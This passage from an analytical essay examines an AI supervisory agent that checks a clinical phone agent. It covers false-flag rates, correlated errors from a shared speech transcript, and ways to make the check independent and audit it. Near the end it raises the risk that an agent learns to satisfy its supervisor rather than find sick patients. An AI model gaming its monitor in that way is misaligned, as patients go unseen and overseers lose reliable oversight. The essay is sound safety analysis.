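The calculation holds only if nurses act on the flags. The ten nurses together get about nine flags a week, and only one in 32 is real. There is a one-in-five chance that 50 flags in a row, or nearly six weeks' worth, are false. If the nurses share the flags equally, about two will go a year without a real one.

At the hypothetical clinic, 97% of the supervisory agent's flags would be false. No published study seems to have measured how nurses respond to one with such a high rate of false alarms, but the evidence from other alarms isn't encouraging. Nurses at Kaiser Permanente reportedly had trouble trusting alerts that were false about half the time.

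A nurse who doubts the flags will probably read the agent's report first, see "no concerns", and move on. If nurses phone only half the flagged patients and choose them no better than chance, they reach seven of the 14. They would do worse than chance if they skipped the patients with the most reassuring reports, since a missed patient's report is reassuring almost by definition.

Flags would be more useful if each came with the sentence that triggered it. A nurse can judge "stools black as tar, on a blood thinner" in seconds, but she can learn little from a risk score of 0.71. STEWARD's written reasons could serve this purpose, though AI explanations have a mixed record.

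The clinic could also treat the flags as an audit list. A nurse would listen to the nine flagged calls in a fixed hour or so each week, expecting nearly all of them to be fine. This would be much less irritating than having nine false alarms interrupt her work. Because it would also delay her review, flags for possible emergencies, such as bleeding or chest pain, should still reach her at once.

### When both systems read the same wrong words

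With a second system supervising the first, a patient who needs a clinician is missed only if both systems fail. The invented clinic's agent misses 5% of these patients. If the supervisor also missed 5%, and its mistakes were independent of the agent's, both would miss about 0.25%, or fewer than one patient a year. Hippocratic AI uses similar reasoning when it argues that safety requires redundancy because a single model is a single point of failure.

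The agent and its supervisor may depend on the same transcript. If the speech recogniser turns "now" into "no", the agent records no pain, and a supervisor that reads the transcript finds no error by the agent. With Polaris's supervisor models, the error rate for recognising medical speech was still 7.3%.

Suppose that ten of the invented clinic's 15 misses begin with a misheard answer. Those ten look like correctly handled calls to the supervisor, so it flags only 5% of them, while still flagging 95% of the other five. It catches about five misses instead of 14. The total number of flags falls only from 451 to 442, so nurses would have no way to notice the difference.

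Ten out of 15 is an assumption, but not a far-fetched one. Misheard or misunderstood answers caused most of the disagreements in the English Dora study. Some of these errors are visible in the transcript. A supervisor could question an answer recorded as "no, yes", for example, but not a clear and plausible "no".

ADVOCATE's first-year evaluation may not reveal this weakness because it uses synthetic patients. If their answers reach both systems as clean text, the supervisor could meet its 85% target without being tested on misheard answers. The second-year evaluation is due to include real users, and would be a much better test if they speak to the agent over an ordinary phone line.

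The two systems may also share gaps in medical knowledge. ARPA-H rules out proposals to build a foundation model (the large general-purpose model underneath an agent) from scratch, so the supervisor and the agents will be built on existing ones. OpenAI is a partner in STEWARD, and UpDoc (2026) lists OpenAI among the companies joining UpDoc's project. OpenAI's involvement in both projects doesn't establish that the two systems will use the same model, but if they do, separate training later may not remove a mistake that both inherited.

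Two of the heart failure agents have a different kind of safeguard. UpDoc's uses rules written by clinicians to check every proposed action, and Atman's makes clinical decisions with a fixed program that contains more than 9,000 explicit criteria. Fixed rules are unlikely to contain the same medical errors as a language model, and a cardiologist can inspect them. But in Atman's system a language model still handles the conversation and interprets the records. If it records that a dizzy patient feels fine, the program may apply its rules correctly to that wrong information and approve a higher dose.

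### Making the second check independent

The most direct remedy for a shared transcript is to give the supervisor the recording and a different speech recogniser. If the second recogniser correctly transcribed five of the ten misheard answers, the 95% supervisor would catch about ten misses a year instead of five. The supervisor would also raise more false flags, because two recognisers often disagree about words that don't matter. Polaris already does something similar for Arabic, using majority voting across several recognisers to identify the names of medicines.

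The system can also ask the patient again, as Polaris does when the recogniser has low confidence or an answer seems implausible. Mukherjee and colleagues report that errors in clarifying misunderstandings fell from 7.8% for the conversational model alone to 2.0% for the full system. The wording needs care, as with the floaters in Maastricht. "You mentioned spots in your vision. Are they new?" is safer than repeating the same yes-or-no question, but the system can say this only if it recognised the patient's mention of spots.

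The strongest check uses information from outside the call. A supervisor could compare a heart failure patient's claim to feel well with a reading from his home scale, since rapid weight gain can mean that fluid is building up. ADVOCATE's agents will have access to health records and wearable data, so they may have more to check against than a clinic that only makes phone calls.

A follow-up clinic has more time for supervision than ADVOCATE does. A supervisor that must approve an answer during a conversation has about a second, but one that checks completed calls can spend ten minutes on each. It can process the recording again and read the whole record, and a nurse can still phone the patient the same morning.

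### Relying on the supervisor

Unlike nurses, an AI supervisor applies the same checks to the last call on a Friday as to the first on a Monday, and a clinic can run it on every call without hiring anyone. But the clinic now assumes a call needs no attention when the supervisor doesn't flag it, as it used to when the agent didn't. After the supervisor has flagged 451 closed calls, 8,294 remain. If the two systems fail independently, those remaining calls include fewer than one miss in an average year. If ten of the 15 misses begin with a misheard answer, they include about ten. Nurses would notice little difference between the two cases.

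Staff may also check less because they believe something else is checking. Researchers don't seem to have studied this with supervisory agents, but some hospital staff may have relied on Oxevision in this way. Managers could make the same mistake by cancelling the random audit once the supervisor is running. ADVOCATE's designers intend clinicians to rely on the supervisor instead of approving each decision. The safety of this will depend on how well the health systems monitor the supervisor.

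A supervisor that stops working is fairly easy to detect. The invented clinic expects about nine flags a week, so a week with none would almost certainly mean a fault. Even false flags help here, because they raise the number expected each week.

It is harder to notice when the two systems gradually become less independent. Both of ADVOCATE's systems will learn from clinicians' feedback, and STEWARD will also give feedback to the agents it checks. This should correct many errors. But if nurses dismiss flags without phoning the patients, the supervisor may learn to stop raising flags of that kind, even when they are correct. An agent that learns from the supervisor's objections could also become better at satisfying the supervisor than at finding sick patients. The clinic should therefore not train either system on a dismissed flag unless someone has checked the patient.

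The supervisor would have to flag 72 out of 72 misses before a clinic could conclude that it catches at least 95% of them, and the invented clinic's agent would take nearly five years to produce that many. Testing with seeded cases is quicker, provided they resemble the calls the agent gets wrong. Staff could keep recordings of confirmed misses and play the audio to both systems after each update, since a corrected transcript would remove the error they need to catch.

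The random audit should also continue, with a separate count for calls that both systems passed. At the usual 5%, nurses would listen to about 415 of those calls a year. If ten misses remained among all the calls both systems passed, the sample would have a 40% chance of including at least one. The clinic would therefore need several years of audits, or pooled results from other clinics with the same two systems, to tell whether the supervisor had eliminated most of the misses.
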